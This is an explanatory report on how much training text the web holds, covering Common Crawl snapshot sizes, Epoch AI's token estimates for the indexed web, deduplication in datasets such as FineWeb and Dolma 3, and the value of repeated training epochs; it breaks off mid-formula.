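# How much text is on the web: Common Crawl and the indexed web measured in tokens

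## How much text does Common Crawl hold?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, most of which comes from public web pages. Developers have trained successive models on more and more of it, so people who forecast AI progress want to know how much there is. They measure it in tokens, which are the words or parts of words that a model reads.

Much of the discussion starts from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the public web archive Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens (130T), the pages that search engines index about 510T, and the whole web, including closed social media, about 3,100T. All three figures include text too poor or too repetitive to train on. Common Crawl is the only one of the three that anyone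 can download and count, and the estimate for the indexed web uses Common Crawl's average page size.

### Tokens and bytes

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most current tokenizers are built by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair of pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary has many thousands of pieces. Common English words become one token each, and rare words become several. Villalobos and colleagues based their estimates on cl100k_base, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4, which averages 4.4 bytes per token on RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. An English word with its space takes about 5.5 bytes in that collection, so a token is about 0.8 of a word.

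The number of bytes per token differs by script for two reasons. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. The tokenizer's merges also depend on its training sample, so a tokenizer trained mostly on English has long pieces for English and short ones for everything else. cl100k_base averages 2.1 bytes per token on modern Chinese poetry, 2.25 on mathematics problems and 3.8 on computer code. (The paper labels these figures as characters per token but uses them as bytes, and for Chinese only bytes make sense.) The tokenizer of Command R+, a model from Cohere, averages 3.2 bytes per token on the same poetry, so it produces about a third fewer tokens. On English books the two tokenizers differ by about 3%.

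Epoch AI estimates 4 bytes per token, with a 95% interval of 2 to 5. Every total below would double at 2 bytes per token and fall by a fifth at 5.

### What the crawler collects and what it misses

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It has saved web pages since 2008 and now releases a new snapshot about once a month. Its crawler favours sites close to the well-linked core of the web, limits how often it contacts any one server, and obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what a site's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. It misses most pages behind a paywall or login. It cut files off at 1 MiB until March 2025 and now cuts them off at 5 MiB. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, found that about 90% of the April 2026 snapshot was HTML, with tens of millions of PDFs in the remainder. The plain-text files that Common Crawl publishes with each snapshot come only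 from the HTML.

A page count for Common Crawl can refer to captures, unique addresses, or unique content. A capture is one saved copy of one page. Common Crawl sorts its captures into first visits, revisits to addresses already in the archive, and duplicates, where the crawler saved one address twice within a single snapshot. A count of unique addresses leaves out the revisits and duplicates. A count of unique content is the number of distinct digests, which are short fingerprints computed from each page.

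Counting by unique address or by unique digest can count the same text more than once. An article at five addresses counts five times by address. Epoch AI's 130T figure is based on unique addresses. A digest changes when a single byte of the page does, so a new date or advertisement is enough to make an old article count as new. This seems to happen often. Most captures in a recent snapshot are of addresses the crawler had visited before, yet Common Crawl finds that two snapshots share very little identical content, about the size of the 1% error in its counting method.

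Three members of Common Crawl's staff have studied how much the crawler repeats itself. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, treat each crawl as a draw from an urn whose contents slowly change, and apply the model to domains (the registered names of sites) in snapshots from 2020 to 2025. If all domains behaved alike, the share of one snapshot's domains that turn up again Δt crawls later would decay steadily towards zero. A better fit is

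g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) · c · α^Δt

κ is the fraction of domains that belong to a permanent core, which every crawl includes. For a domain outside the core, α is the chance that it survives from one crawl to the next, and c is the chance that a given crawl picks it up. The estimate of κ was about 0.4, and a fit to the number of distinct domains seen over consecutive crawls gave about the same value. So the crawler keeps returning to a large fixed set of sites while the rest change. The urn holds only domains that the crawler's rules admit, so the result does not measure Common Crawl's coverage of the whole web.

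### One snapshot

In June 2026 the crawler saved 2.10 billion pages, or 354.59 TiB uncompressed, according to Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat (2026), in *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. That is about 390 TB, and nearly all of it is page code, scripts and other material that no reader sees. Villalobos and colleagues put the plain text on an average page at about 6,100 bytes in 2013 and 8,200 bytes in 2021. With the later figure:

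2.10 billion pages × 8,200 bytes ≈ 17 TB of text

17 TB ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 4.3T tokens

The text is therefore under 5% of the bytes. As a rough check, the plain-text files for the same snapshot take up 5.69 TiB compressed. To fit in that space, 17 TB of text would have to shrink by a factor of about 2.8, which is ordinary for this kind of compression. If anything, 4.3T is a little low, because the average page had been growing by 2% to 4% a year, and five more years of that would add 10% to 20%.

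Most of this text came from addresses that had appeared in earlier crawls. Only 479 million of the addresses were new, and at the same rates they hold about 1T tokens. June added fewer new addresses than May or August. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 668 million and Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 0.7 billion, about 1.4T tokens each.

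The snapshots have also become smaller, although this removes nothing from the archive. *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Çelikkanat, Ostendorff and Stewart, 2025) reported 2.61 billion pages and 468 TiB. A year later Common Crawl reported 2.16 billion pages and 371.19 TiB, which is 17% fewer pages and 21% fewer bytes. This comparison somewhat overstates the decline, because the October 2025 snapshot was the largest between August 2025 and October 2026. Page counts fell over the following winter to a low of 1.97 billion in March 2026 and have stayed between 2.10 and 2.19 billion since April.

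### The whole archive

Epoch AI estimates the text in the whole archive from 75 billion unique addresses and an average of 7,000 bytes per page, which is lower than the 2021 figure because older pages are shorter. That gives 525 TB of text, or about 130T tokens, with a 95% interval of 100T to 260T. The same paper also gives Common Crawl's size as over 250 billion pages, counting every capture. At the same averages, that would be about 440T tokens. The second total is higher because the crawler captured each address a little over three times on average.

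The latest cumulative figure on Common Crawl's site is over 300 billion pages, again counting captures, which would make about 525T tokens. The site also advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, which does not match the 2026 snapshots however they are counted. Nobody seems to have updated the figure of 75 billion addresses. If 0.5 to 0.75 billion new addresses arrived each month from mid-2024 on, the total would reach around 90 billion by October 2026, or 160T tokens, which is still well inside Epoch AI's interval.

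| Body of text | Pages | Text per page | Raw tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New addresses, June 2026 | 479 million | 8,200 bytes | 1T |
| All of the June 2026 snapshot | 2.10 billion | 8,200 bytes | 4.3T |
| Unique addresses, 2024 | 75 billion | 7,000 bytes | 130T |
| Captures, 2024 | 250 billion | 7,000 bytes | 440T |
| Captures, 2026 | over 300 billion | 7,000 bytes | over 525T |

These estimates all come from multiplying averages, but two groups have extracted the text and counted it. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did so for *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a project for comparing ways of filtering training data. Their unfiltered pool draws on every Common Crawl snapshot before 2023 and contains about 200 billion documents and 240T tokens. Because the pool includes duplicates, the comparable estimate is the 440T for captures. Epoch AI's 130T is smaller than DCLM's pool mainly because it counts each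 address once.

Even on that basis, the pool averages 1,200 tokens per document, fewer than the 1,750 implied by Epoch AI's averages (7,000 bytes at 4 bytes per token). At 1,200 tokens a page, the 75 billion unique addresses would hold 90T tokens, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Much of the gap probably comes from the extraction, because DCLM's software tries to discard menus, footers and similar clutter, and many pages contain little else. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar extractor to samples from every snapshot between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that only 58% of the 194.9 billion captures contain at least 500 characters of main text.

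The other pool is RedPajama-V2, which Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe in *RedPajama*. It contains over 100 billion documents and over 100T tokens from 84 snapshots, all in English, German, French, Spanish or Italian. It too contains duplicates, but its makers supply a list of them so that users can remove them. About 30T tokens remain after removing the duplicates and the documents its makers ranked lowest for quality. The full total is close to Epoch AI's 130T only by coincidence, since it includes repeated pages and covers five languages, while Epoch AI's figure is an estimate for distinct addresses in all languages.

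### Languages

Epoch AI reports that about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but the share depends on how pages in more than one language are counted. Common Crawl's language detector can name up to three languages for a page, and the official tables count only the first. Visokay and colleagues counted mixed pages separately. Among pages with at least 500 characters of text in August 2026, they found that 35.9% were in English only, 25.0% were in English and another language, and 37.3% were in other languages, with the rest unidentified. Epoch AI's figure falls between their 36% for English alone and the 61% that includes mixed pages. The English-only share was slightly higher in January 2019, at 39.0%.

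Counts of websites give a similar share for English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports English on 49.5% of sites in August 2026. Such counts can mislead for other languages, because a site can have one page or ten million. Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of sites in the W3Techs figures cited in Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), yet it is one of the largest languages in datasets that researchers have filtered from Common Crawl. Page shares also differ from token shares, because page length and bytes per token vary by language.

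The best-known filtered collection for languages other than English is FineWeb2, from Hugging Face. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model that used part of FineWeb2, describes the collection as roughly 3T tokens in 5 billion documents, drawn from 96 snapshots between 2013 and April 2024. If a little over half of Common Crawl's 130T tokens are in languages other than English, those languages account for around 70T, and FineWeb2 keeps about 4% of that. This estimate is crude because it treats a share of pages as a share of tokens.

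The amount of text in FineWeb2 varies widely by language. *Apertus* (2025), a model report, counts 1,811 languages in the collection and notes that the volume drops off quickly after the largest. It applied strict quality filters only to the 20 languages with the most text and used the others without further filtering. *TREX* (2026) lists disk sizes for FineWeb2-HQ, a selection of the top 10% of documents in each of the larger languages. Russian leads with 1.2 TB, followed by Chinese (784 GB), German (618 GB), Spanish (515 GB) and French (483 GB), while Swedish has 61 GB. These sizes show the order of the languages but not their token counts.

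In September 2025, *Apertus* called FineWeb2 the largest open multilingual web-crawl dataset. Later that year, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen et al., 2025) released 30T tokens in almost 200 languages. That total includes English and draws on Internet Archive crawls as well as Common Crawl, so it does not show that Common Crawl holds ten times more usable non-English text than FineWeb2 contains.

### Pages written by AI

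Epoch AI aimed to estimate the stock of human text, but crawlers also save text written by AI. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how common AI text is. They drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of the 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a freely available detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted a page as showing signs of AI writing or editing if it scored 0.2 or more.

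The free version of a detector flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot for AI-generated text. Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages dated after that release, the share was 35%, but this figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and they are not a random selection. Pew Research Center checked 62,370 of the pages with the detector's commercial version, and the two versions agreed on 96% of them. The free version also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms.

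Using the same archive, Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had written or edited text on 24% of pages in August 2026, and on 33% of English-only pages, more than three times Pew's figure. They used the same free detector and added a second one for English. The main difference is that they estimated the detectors' false positive and false negative rates, using labelled texts and snapshots from before 2022, and corrected for them. They criticise Pew for reporting the share of flagged pages without correction. They also left out pages with under 500 characters of main text. Neither study breaks down the gap between their results, so it is hard to say how much comes from the correction and how much from the choice of pages.

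The choice between the two estimates matters little for the 2024 figure of 130T tokens, since most of those captures predate ChatGPT, but it matters more for current crawls. On the higher estimate, about 1T of the 4.3T tokens in a 2026 snapshot are on pages with at least some AI text, though a page that AI edited may still be largely a person's work. The share is probably even higher among the 1T to 1.5T tokens at new addresses each month, where recently published pages are likely to be more common.

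## How large is the indexed web, and how did Epoch AI estimate it?

The indexed web is harder to measure than Common Crawl. Estimates use Google's index as a stand-in, and Google publishes neither the index nor a count of its pages. Epoch AI therefore estimated the index's size from the number of results Google reports for a set of words. Its central estimate of 250 billion pages, a little over three times Common Crawl's 75 billion unique addresses, is the basis for the estimate of 510T tokens.

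### Estimating an index from word counts

Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, described the method and reported nearly nine years of daily results. It requires a sample of web pages whose full text the researchers have. They choose a set of words, called pivot words, and take three steps for each one:

1. Measure the share of pages in the sample that contain the word.
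2. Search for the word and note how many results the search engine reports (the hit count).
3. Divide the hit count by the share.

The average over all the words is the estimate. Here is an invented example, with a sample of 1,000 pages and three pivot words:

| Pivot word | Pages in the sample | Hit count | Implied size of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| music | 200 (20%) | 20 billion | 100 billion |
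| river | 50 (5%) | 6 billion | 120 billion |
| algebra | 2 (0.2%) | 280 million | 140 billion |

The three estimates average 120 billion pages. They differ because a word is never exactly as common in the sample as in the index. The estimate from "algebra" is the least reliable, since one more page containing the word in the sample would have cut it by a third.

Van den Bosch and colleagues ranked words by their frequency in a sample of 531,624 pages from DMOZ, a web directory compiled by hand, and picked pivot words at ever wider intervals down the list. A random choice would have given them mainly rare words like "algebra", because most of the distinct words in any large body of text are rare. They chose 28 pivot words, including "and", "people", "basketball" and "psychologists", and from March 2006 they sent all of them to Google and Bing every day.

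They also tested the method on collections whose size they knew. Its estimate was 1.3% too low for a separate set of DMOZ pages, 3.6% too high for the English Wikipedia, and 7% too low for a collection of Reuters news stories. For an archive of *New York Times* articles it was 126% too high, probably because the articles were longer. They averaged 837 words, compared with 478 for the DMOZ pages, and a longer document is more likely to contain any given word. Estimates from individual words also varied widely. For Wikipedia, their mean was 2.2 million articles and their standard deviation was 1.4 million.

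### Epoch AI's calculation

Villalobos and colleagues repeated the procedure for the 2024 version of their paper, using 100 pivot words and word frequencies from RefinedWeb. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range of 100 to 1,200 billion. The mean was higher, at 330 billion, because some words gave very high estimates.

That range shows how much the estimates from different words vary. If their errors were independent, averaging 100 estimates would give a much narrower range. But a fault in Google's hit counts could bias every estimate in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that bias, so it makes sense to keep the wide range.

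The conversion to tokens works as it did for Common Crawl, with an added factor for growth:

tokens = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte × growth since the base year

With the central values, and before any growth, this gives

250 billion × 7,000 × ¼ ≈ 440T

The published median is 510T, with an interval of 130T to 2,100T. It differs from the 440T given by the central values because Epoch AI ran a simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and calculates the total. The median would match 440T if every range extended by the same factor above and below its central value, but these ranges do not. The range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, extends further below the central value of 4 than above it, which pushes the median up. Using the midpoint of 3.5 bytes instead of 4 gives 500T. The range for the number of pages is also uneven, extending upwards by a factor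 of nearly 5 and downwards by a factor of 2.5.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the page count. The top of its range is 12 times the bottom, compared with 16 times for the final estimate.

### Can Google's hit counts be trusted?

The daily series gives reason for doubt. Van den Bosch and colleagues' estimate for Google peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011. It was below 2 billion on 24 November 2014 and back at 45.7 billion on 5 January 2015. Estimates based on common and rare words rose and fell together, so noise in individual words did not cause the swings. The researchers concluded that the index was changing, and noted that 20 of Google's 24 announced changes to its indexing or ranking coincided with jumps in the estimate. But a change in how Google calculates hit counts would also move the estimates for every word at once, and it seems a likelier explanation for a twentyfold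 rise in six weeks.

Google's hit counts are themselves estimates. As van den Bosch and colleagues explain, a modern search engine stops looking once it has found enough good results, and extrapolates the total from the part of the list it has read. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, described a similar shortcut when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company. He said Google sorts the list of pages for each word so that the pages likely to be good come first, because the lists are too long to read to the end (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023).

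The hit count also depends on which Google interface supplies it. Epoch AI used the Custom Search JSON API, which lets programs send searches to Google. The API reports about twice as many hits as Google's ordinary results page, which van den Bosch and colleagues used. Halving Epoch AI's estimate would give 125 billion pages and about 255T tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues say this difference is the main reason their page count is so much higher than the earlier ones. It cannot be the whole reason, since 125 billion is still two and a half times the highest figure in the daily series. The gap is even wider for later figures. De Kunder, one of the researchers behind the series, has continued it on the website *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (2025), where the last estimate, for 15 January 2025, is "at least 3.98 billion pages" for Google and Bing combined.

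### What Google has said in court

Nayak testified on the morning of 18 October 2023 that Google's index held "hundreds of billions of documents", out of trillions on the web (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). This fits Epoch AI's estimate of 250 billion and means that the estimate of 3.98 billion is far too low.

A more precise figure of 400 billion documents has circulated since the trial, and Villalobos and colleagues cite an article with that figure in its headline. The number came from the government's lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, who asked Nayak whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak did not confirm it, answering, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." He agreed that the number of documents had come down for a time, but did not know whether the size of the index had changed in the previous three years. Dintzer may well have taken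 the figure from an internal Google document. At Epoch AI's averages, 400 billion pages would hold 700T tokens.

| Basis of the estimate | Date | Pages | Tokens at 7,000 bytes per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on Google's results page, highest estimate | December 2011 | 49.4 billion | 86T |
| Hits on Google's results page, low point | November 2014 | 1.96 billion | 3T |
| Hits on Google's and Bing's results pages | January 2025 | 3.98 billion | 7T |
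| Hits from Google's programming interface (Epoch AI) | 2024 | 250 billion | 440T |
| Government lawyer's figure | 2020 | 400 billion | 700T |

No newer figure for Google's index seems to be public, and producing one is getting harder. De Kunder's site has been unable to collect data from Google since January 2025. Google's *Custom Search JSON API*, which documents the interface Epoch AI used, says that the interface is closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027. Until then, existing customers get 100 free searches a day, just enough to repeat Epoch AI's run. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* recommends a replacement that covers up to 50 domains, too few to estimate the whole index. Google also has a product that searches the full web, but customers have to ask about its features and price.

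### Does the sample resemble the index?

The method assumes that words are as common in the sample as in Google's index. Word frequencies change over time, but Villalobos and colleagues found that the choice of year changed the estimate by less than 10% when they compared web pages from different years between 2013 and 2021.

Language could matter more. English words occur mostly on English pages, so if English is rarer in the index than in the sample, each hit represents more pages. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet, which Villalobos and colleagues cite, estimated that English made up around 20% of web content in 2023. If that is right, the estimate should be 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25 times as high, or about 1,150T tokens. They also cite a report with a figure of 58.8%, which would lower the estimate to about 390T.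 Both results are well inside the published interval.

Page length may introduce an error in the other direction. In a tokenizer test, Villalobos and colleagues found that 1,000 RefinedWeb pages averaged 620 to 650 tokens, or about 2,700 bytes, but their formula assumes 7,000 bytes per indexed page. If indexed pages really have two and a half times as much text as pages in the sample, they are more likely to contain any given word, and the method will overcount them as it did the *New York Times* articles. The size of the error is hard to judge because some of the extra text is menus and footers, which contain few of the pivot words. Using 2,700 bytes per page with the same page count would reduce the total to about 170T tokens, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

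### Is the indexed web growing?

The daily estimates for Google fluctuated but showed no upward trend between 2006 and 2015. Villalobos and colleagues found this surprising because the number of internet users was growing by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. They suggest three possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the lack of measured growth is that old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. Most studies of broken links find that between 2% and 16% stop working each year. For an index of 250 billion pages, that would mean losing 5 to 40 billion a year, though the real loss is smaller because some pages will have moved to a new address. Another possibility is that Google limits the size of its index to save money or for engineering reasons, and drops less valuable pages to make room. Google and Common Crawl may also both be missing growth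 outside Western countries, where most new internet users live.

Nayak's testimony supports the idea of a limit on the index's size. He said the number of documents in the index had fallen at times because the average document had become larger and Google was storing more information about each one, so the same storage held fewer of them. He also said Google would not necessarily want to index the whole web, since so much of it is spam. If storage is the limit, the number of pages can fall while the amount of text stays about the same, so a flat page count is weak evidence about how fast people are adding text to the web.

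Epoch AI assumes the indexed web grows by 0% to 10% a year. At that rate, 510T tokens in 2024 would have become 510T to 620T by 2026, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the starting figure. In a later report on how far AI training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI uses about 7% a year, or 50% by the end of the decade. That rate comes from a model of population growth and internet access, not from counts of web pages.

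### Epoch AI's other figures

The 2022 version of the paper is best known for a much smaller estimate of about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or roughly 10T tokens. Training datasets at the time were about half web text and half books, scientific papers, code and news. The researchers estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality dataset. This also capped the amount of web text they counted, however much existed. They expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026.

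In their summary of the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text could work better than hand-picked sources, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Research had also shown that models could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these adjustments raise the estimate from 10T to between 100T and 250T, not far from the 2024 version's 300T estimate of the effective stock.

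The estimates of raw text changed much less. The 2022 version put Common Crawl at 96 trillion words and indexed websites at 221 trillion. At 0.8 words per token, that is 120 trillion and 276 trillion tokens, compared with 130 trillion and 510 trillion in 2024. The main change was in how much of the web Epoch AI considered good enough to train on.

The report on 2030 gives the size of the indexed web as "about 500T words of unique text" in its introduction but as 500 trillion tokens in its data section. 500T words would be 625T tokens, and the report uses 500T tokens to calculate the largest possible training run, so tokens must be the intended unit. The report also describes this total as what remains after deduplication, but the formula behind the 510T doesn't remove duplicates. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an older study that found that about a third of web pages were duplicates of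 others.

Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the 510T estimate in 2025 or 2026, and its summary of the paper still gave the June 2024 figures in May 2026. Villalobos and colleagues project that a single training run will use the whole effective stock in 2028 (median), with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date moves up to 2027 if developers train smaller models on more text than makes the best use of their computing power, as many do to make the finished models cheaper to run.

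## How much of the text is useful for training?

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect because it is spam, page clutter, duplicated, or in a language they don't need, but they can train on the rest more than once. Epoch AI adjusts for both, reducing its raw stock of 510T tokens to an effective stock of about 300T. The first adjustment can be checked against public datasets, and the second against experiments with repeated text.

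### From web pages to FineWeb

Hugging Face built FineWeb, an English dataset of 15T tokens released in 2024, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how they tested each step in building the dataset by training small models that differed only in their data and comparing them on eight benchmarks.

The team first extracted the main content from the HTML, because Common Crawl's own plain-text files include a lot of menus and other clutter. Models trained on the extracted text did better than models trained on those files. The team then dropped sites on a blocklist of adult content and kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English. They don't say how much text these steps removed. The earlier dataset RefinedWeb used similar steps and the same cutoff, and Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) report in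 *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that 48% of documents remained.

Fixed rules then removed text that repeats itself or doesn't look like natural language, such as pages full of symbols, leaving 36T tokens. Based on Epoch AI's averages, all of Common Crawl's captures by 2024 held about 440T tokens, so roughly 8% of the raw text remained after this step.

The fourth step was deduplication, using a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. The chance that any one of these numbers matches between two documents equals s, the share of their distinct runs that appear in both. The FineWeb team split the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 matched in at least one group. The chance of catching a pair is therefore

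1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two documents with similarity s have a 5% chance of being flagged as duplicates when s is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and over 99.9% when it is 0.9. Keeping one random document from each cluster of duplicates, within each snapshot separately, reduced 36T tokens to 20T.

Rules taken from C4, an older dataset, then removed about 7% of the text. The team left out C4's best-known rule, which drops every line that doesn't end in punctuation, because it would have removed around 30%. The team also added three rules of its own, aimed at documents with few punctuated lines, many repeated lines or mostly very short lines, and these removed about 22%. The team measured these shares on a single snapshot, but together they give 20T × 0.93 × 0.78 ≈ 14.5T tokens, which is close to the final size.

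A developer can filter much harder than this. Penedo and colleagues also had a language model rate 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a classifier on most of the ratings, and kept only the 1.3T tokens of FineWeb that the classifier rated highly. A small model trained on this subset, FineWeb-Edu, scored 57% on the science questions of the ARC benchmark, up from 46%, and 37% on the general knowledge test MMLU, up from 33%. But the subset matched ordinary web pages and forums less well, so how much text is useful depends partly on what the model is for.

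### Why FineWeb still contains duplicates

The team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and deleting from each older snapshot anything that a newer one already contained. Only 4T tokens remained, and models trained on a sample of them did little better than models trained on text with no deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked much better.

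To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the 31 billion surviving tokens and another on 171 billion tokens recovered from the deleted part. The deleted text was better, and the surviving text had more advertisements, keyword lists and broken formatting. A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online for years, so newer snapshots already held copies, while the text found only in the 2013 crawl was disproportionately junk. Full deduplication gives junk a larger share of the total because it keeps one copy of everything, whereas keeping a copy from each snapshot gives more weight to pages that last.

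FineWeb has far less than 15T tokens of distinct text. The fully deduplicated version had 4T tokens before the final filtering rules were applied. If those rules removed a quarter of it, as they did from the 20T version, about 3T would remain. On that estimate, the average passage in FineWeb appears about five times, so one pass over the dataset amounts to several passes over its distinct text.

### Seven datasets compared

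The table below lists the best-known datasets made from Common Crawl. All but the last date from 2024 or earlier and are mainly of historical interest. DCLM-Baseline is the filtered version of the pool in *DataComp-LM*, and the chipmaker Nvidia built the dataset in *Nemotron-CC* (2024). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent dataset, Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made to train its open models.

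| Dataset | Snapshots | Languages | Deduplication | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (2020) | 1 | English | Exact repeats of three-sentence spans | 0.17T |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | All up to early 2023 | English | MinHash and exact passages, in 100 separate parts | 5T (0.6T released) |
| RedPajama-V2 (2023) | 84 | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian | Left to users, with duplicates labelled | 30T |
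| FineWeb (2024) | 96 | English | MinHash, within each snapshot | 15T |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | All before 2023 | English | Overlapping word runs, in paragraphs and documents | 3.8T |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | 99 | English | MinHash and exact passages, across snapshots | 6.3T (1.9T of it AI-written) |
| Dolma 3, web pool (2025) | 104 | English | Exact copies across all snapshots, then MinHash and long passages in separate parts | 8.14T |

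Dolma 3 has the most complete published record of what each processing step removed. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from snapshots up to the end of 2024. Filtering rules, including one that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies, and deleting them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-duplicates with MinHash left 9.8 billion. The team then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14% of the remaining text. That left 9.67 billion documents, under 4% of the original number, containing 8.14T tokens.

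Ettinger and colleagues trained on only part of this pool. Their training mix contains 4.51T tokens of web text, drawn from 3.15 billion of the documents. They sorted the pool into 24 topics, scored each document for quality, and included the best text up to seven times while leaving out the worst. In their example, the bottom 40% of a topic is left out and the top 5% appears seven times. This avoids FineWeb's problem, because repetition depends on a quality score rather than on how often the crawler saved a page. The unused documents aren't necessarily useless, since the team had limited the mix to about 6T tokens from all sources.

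### Why the totals are not comparable

FineWeb looks almost twice as large as Dolma 3's web pool but probably has less distinct text, 3T to 4T tokens compared with closer to 8T. Even Dolma 3's figure includes some near-copies, because Dolma 3 ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the collection, so similar documents in different parts both survived. RefinedWeb has the same weakness with its 100 parts, although it also removed URLs already kept in another part. The gap between FineWeb's 4T and Dolma 3's 8.14T may come from differences in text extraction and filtering rules, as well as in how thoroughly each team searched for copies.

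The amount of unique text also depends on the unit of comparison. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated lines in a collection that had already been deduplicated across the whole corpus with MinHash. Only 54% of the text was in lines that occurred once, and only 43% was in sentences that occurred once. The most frequent repeats were mostly templates, licences and navigation text, but lines that occurred only a few times included quotations and ordinary paragraphs, which a developer might well want to keep.

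Token counts for the same dataset can also differ. The FineWeb paper puts C4 at 172 billion tokens, while the RefinedWeb paper, which has the same lead author, puts it at about 360 billion.

### Epoch AI's adjustment for quality

Villalobos and colleagues are 95% confident that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. They cite RefinedWeb, whose filters they say removed around 30% of the data, although Penedo and colleagues put the figure at about half. They also cite a 2023 study by Marion and colleagues, who got the best results by discarding half of a deduplicated sample of Common Crawl.

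Epoch AI's range makes more sense as a share of raw text, which is how Epoch AI uses it, because the 510T tokens still include duplicates. Both results seem to support keeping half or more of deduplicated text, which is above that range. But the sample in the second study had already been filtered to 20% of its original size, so the half that Marion and colleagues kept was 10% of the raw text.

Public datasets suggest that the low end of the range is closer to current practice. If 45% of Common Crawl's 130T tokens are in English, Dolma 3's web pool holds about 14% of those 58T tokens. FineWeb2 holds about 4% of the non-English tokens. Together they hold about 11T tokens, or just under 9% of Common Crawl. The same share of the indexed web would be about 44T tokens, compared with about 100T at Epoch AI's central value of 20%. The 44T estimate assumes that the rest of the indexed web resembles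 Common Crawl, and that the text left out of these two datasets would not have helped. The second assumption is doubtful, because FineWeb2 and Dolma 3 were built to provide good training data, which doesn't require finding every usable page.

### Epoch AI's adjustment for repetition

The second adjustment multiplies what is left by 3 to 5, because a model can learn more from text it has already seen. With values near the middle of each range, the effective stock is

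510T × 20% × 4 ≈ 400T

In the paper, Villalobos and colleagues give the same figure for 2028, their median date for using up the stock. In their summary, they give about 300T, with a 90% interval of 100T to 1,000T. Differences in how they account for repetition and growth could explain the gap. The summary gives the benefit of repetition as 2 to 5 times, and using the geometric midpoint of 3.2 lowers the result to about 320T. Growth of 5% a year until 2028 would then raise it to about 390T.

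Most of the uncertainty comes from the raw stock, whose range spans a factor of 16, compared with 4 for quality and less than 2 for repetition. Multiplying the 44T tokens from public datasets by 4 gives about 175T, which is still inside the published interval. But the multiplier only makes sense for distinct text, so applying it to a dataset like FineWeb would count much of the repetition twice.

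### What is a second reading worth?

Epoch AI based its multiplier on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. One of the largest processed 178 billion tokens in training. When these came from four full passes, called epochs, over the same 44 billion tokens, the model's loss, or error in predicting unseen text, was only 0.5% higher than when every token was new.

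From these runs they fitted a formula for D′, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

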